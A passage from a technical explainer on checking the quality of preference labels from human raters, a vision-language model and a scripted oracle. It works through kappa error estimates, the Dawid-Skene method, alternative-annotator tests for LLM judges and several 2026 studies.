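Having a second rater label all 300 pairs would be a cheaper check, at $150. If the two raters are equally accurate and make independent errors, the kappa between them is (1 − 2*e*)², which doesn't require dividing by a small number. In the invented audit, the expected kappa is 0.97 for outcome pairs, 0.75 for manner pairs and 0.67 for contact pairs.

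Suppose the two people reach a kappa of 0.65 on contact pairs. The standard error is about 0.08, so the team can be fairly confident that its human labels are good. The VLM's value is less certain. Its measured kappa with the first rater is 0.10, but the true value could easily be 0.20. At 0.20, its labels would cost about $0.33 for the same information as a human label, less than half the human price. The stronger reason to use people is that the VLM may be barely better than chance. If it is right 56% of the time, a systematic preference that affects only a few pairs in a hundred could outweigh the useful signal in its labels.

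The second rater also gives the team four sources, so it can calculate each source's accuracy from three different sets of three. If the errors are independent, the three results should be about the same. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots for personal questions, provides enough data to try this. Two experts and three language models labelled whether chatbot responses were "oracular", and the paper reports the kappa for every pair of labellers. For the first expert, (1 − 2*e*)² is 0.63 to 0.73 when the other expert is one of the three sources, but 0.48 to 0.57 when both of the other sources are language models.

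Shared errors would produce that gap. Either the language models make some of the same mistakes or the two experts do, and the kappas can't show which. When the same labellers classified the user's role in a prompt, the ranges were closer, at 0.69 to 0.79 and 0.63 to 0.71. A team that finds such a gap should look at the pairs where the people agreed on one answer and the models agreed on the other.

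### The Dawid-Skene method

The three-kappa formula gives each source a single error rate. The Dawid-Skene method, published in 1979, estimates a full confusion matrix for each source, which lists how often it gives each answer for each true answer. A typical version works like this:

1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Use those guesses to estimate each source's confusion matrix and how common each true answer is.
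3. Use the matrices to calculate the probability of each true answer for every pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose that on a manner pair the oracle and the VLM choose A and the human chooses B. If A and B are equally common and the accuracies in the table above are correct, then

$$P(B) = \frac{0.38 \times 0.93 \times 0.15}{0.38 \times 0.93 \times 0.15 + 0.62 \times 0.07 \times 0.85} \approx 0.6$$

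The human's single vote slightly outweighs the other two. If the human and the VLM both choose A and the oracle chooses B, the probability of A is about 98%.

The matrices are most useful when a source's errors are lopsided. With "first" and "second" as the two answers, the matrix for the Ovis2 model that Müller and Kudenko tested would show a high rate of "second" answers whichever image was better, so the method would give those answers little weight. Ties need only a third row and column. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when the kappa between models is below 0.4 or one model seems to have a bias of its own. It also describes GLAD, which gives each source one ability score and each item a difficulty score. GLAD may suit a mix of easy and hard pairs better, but it assumes that each source's errors are symmetric.

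With only two sources, the method needs extra information, because one table of their agreements can't determine both confusion matrices. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to combine labels from two language models, but set the starting values with 400 human labels.

Dawid-Skene also assumes independent errors, so it doesn't correct for shared mistakes. When all three sources choose A on a manner pair, it gives A a probability of about 99%, even if all three misread the video in the same way. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that a simpler measure, the entropy of the votes, has the same limitation, since it is zero for any unanimous panel, right or wrong. Some newer methods model the correlations between judges, such as CARE, which is described in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026). Checking a random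 sample of unanimous pairs is still the most direct protection.

### Testing whether a VLM can replace a rater

Before the team hands the manner pairs to the VLM, it may want to check whether the VLM rates them as well as another person would. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the model or that rater agrees better with the others.

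Suppose three raters label 100 pairs. On 80 pairs, the VLM and the left-out rater do equally well, either because they chose the same video or because the other two raters disagreed with each other. On the remaining 20, the VLM matches the other two raters 8 times and the left-out rater matches them 12 times. The VLM is therefore at least as good on 88% of the pairs and the rater on 92%, a gap of 4 points with a standard error of about 4.5.

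The test allows the model to be slightly worse than a human rater because it is cheaper. The researchers set this margin at 20 points for experts, 15 for skilled raters and 10 for crowd workers. The 4-point gap is well within the margin for experts, so the VLM would pass. With the crowd-worker margin, the gap is only 1.3 standard errors below the limit, so the VLM would fail on the same data. To pass overall, the model must pass against at least half the raters, after a correction for running several tests.

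Calderon and colleagues tried six language models from 2024 on ten datasets. With a simple prompt, none passed on MT-Bench, the only dataset made up of preference pairs. On images of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. A team that tested all its pairs together could miss such a difference, so it should test each kind separately.

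The original test requires the same raters to label every item, which rules out most crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares the two panels' agreement using Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the model may increase disagreement by up to 10%. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed panel's alpha may fall to 0.56. About 100 items are often enough.

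Of 201 combinations of model and dataset, 71 passed with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 95 passed when each model used its best prompt. One image dataset also had known correct labels, which made it possible to check the verdicts. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

Visual preferences are a harder case because the human raters barely agreed. Their alpha was only 0.04 to 0.12 on three sets of image and video preferences. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2, because below 0.1 a model that answers at random can start to pass. A team whose raters agree that little should improve its instructions before asking whether a VLM can replace the raters. Omar and colleagues also note that a bias shared by people and the model limits any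 test based on human labels, although in their simulation of such a bias the test still passed fewer than 5% of the worse models.

In the invented audit, testing the VLM on manner pairs would take three human labels for each of the 100 pairs. If the team has already paid for a second rater, a third costs another $50. The test doesn't depend on the candidate being a VLM, so the team could also run it on the oracle's labels.

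### Published audits that come close

Several studies contain part of a three-source audit. The image-outlining study compares people with a written oracle. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) compares eight models' judgments with robots' true progress. The models ordered between 61% and 72% of pairs correctly, with Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all at about 71–72%. If the true progress values are exact, (1 − 2*e*)² ranges from 0.05 to 0.19, so one label from the best model is worth almost four from the worst. The best model's 0.19 is still far below the invented VLM's 0.66 on outcome pairs, perhaps because many of the real pairs were closer.

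In *PADMÉ* (2026), a study of how to evaluate AI judges, three people labelled 150 pairs that also had a synthetic label. The kappa between any two of them ranged from 0.12 to 0.63. On the pairs that passed the paper's filters, replacing one person with the synthetic label raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.383 to 0.496. A synthetic label can therefore agree with a group of people better than they agree with one another, though this doesn't prove that the label is right.

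The *PRIMT* study comes closest to a full audit of this kind. Wang and colleagues scored both a VLM and a language model against the experts' labels on their 200 button-pressing pairs, and Meta-World's reward function could label the same pairs in seconds. Adding those labels and publishing the agreement counts would make the experiment the first full audit, with almost no extra work.
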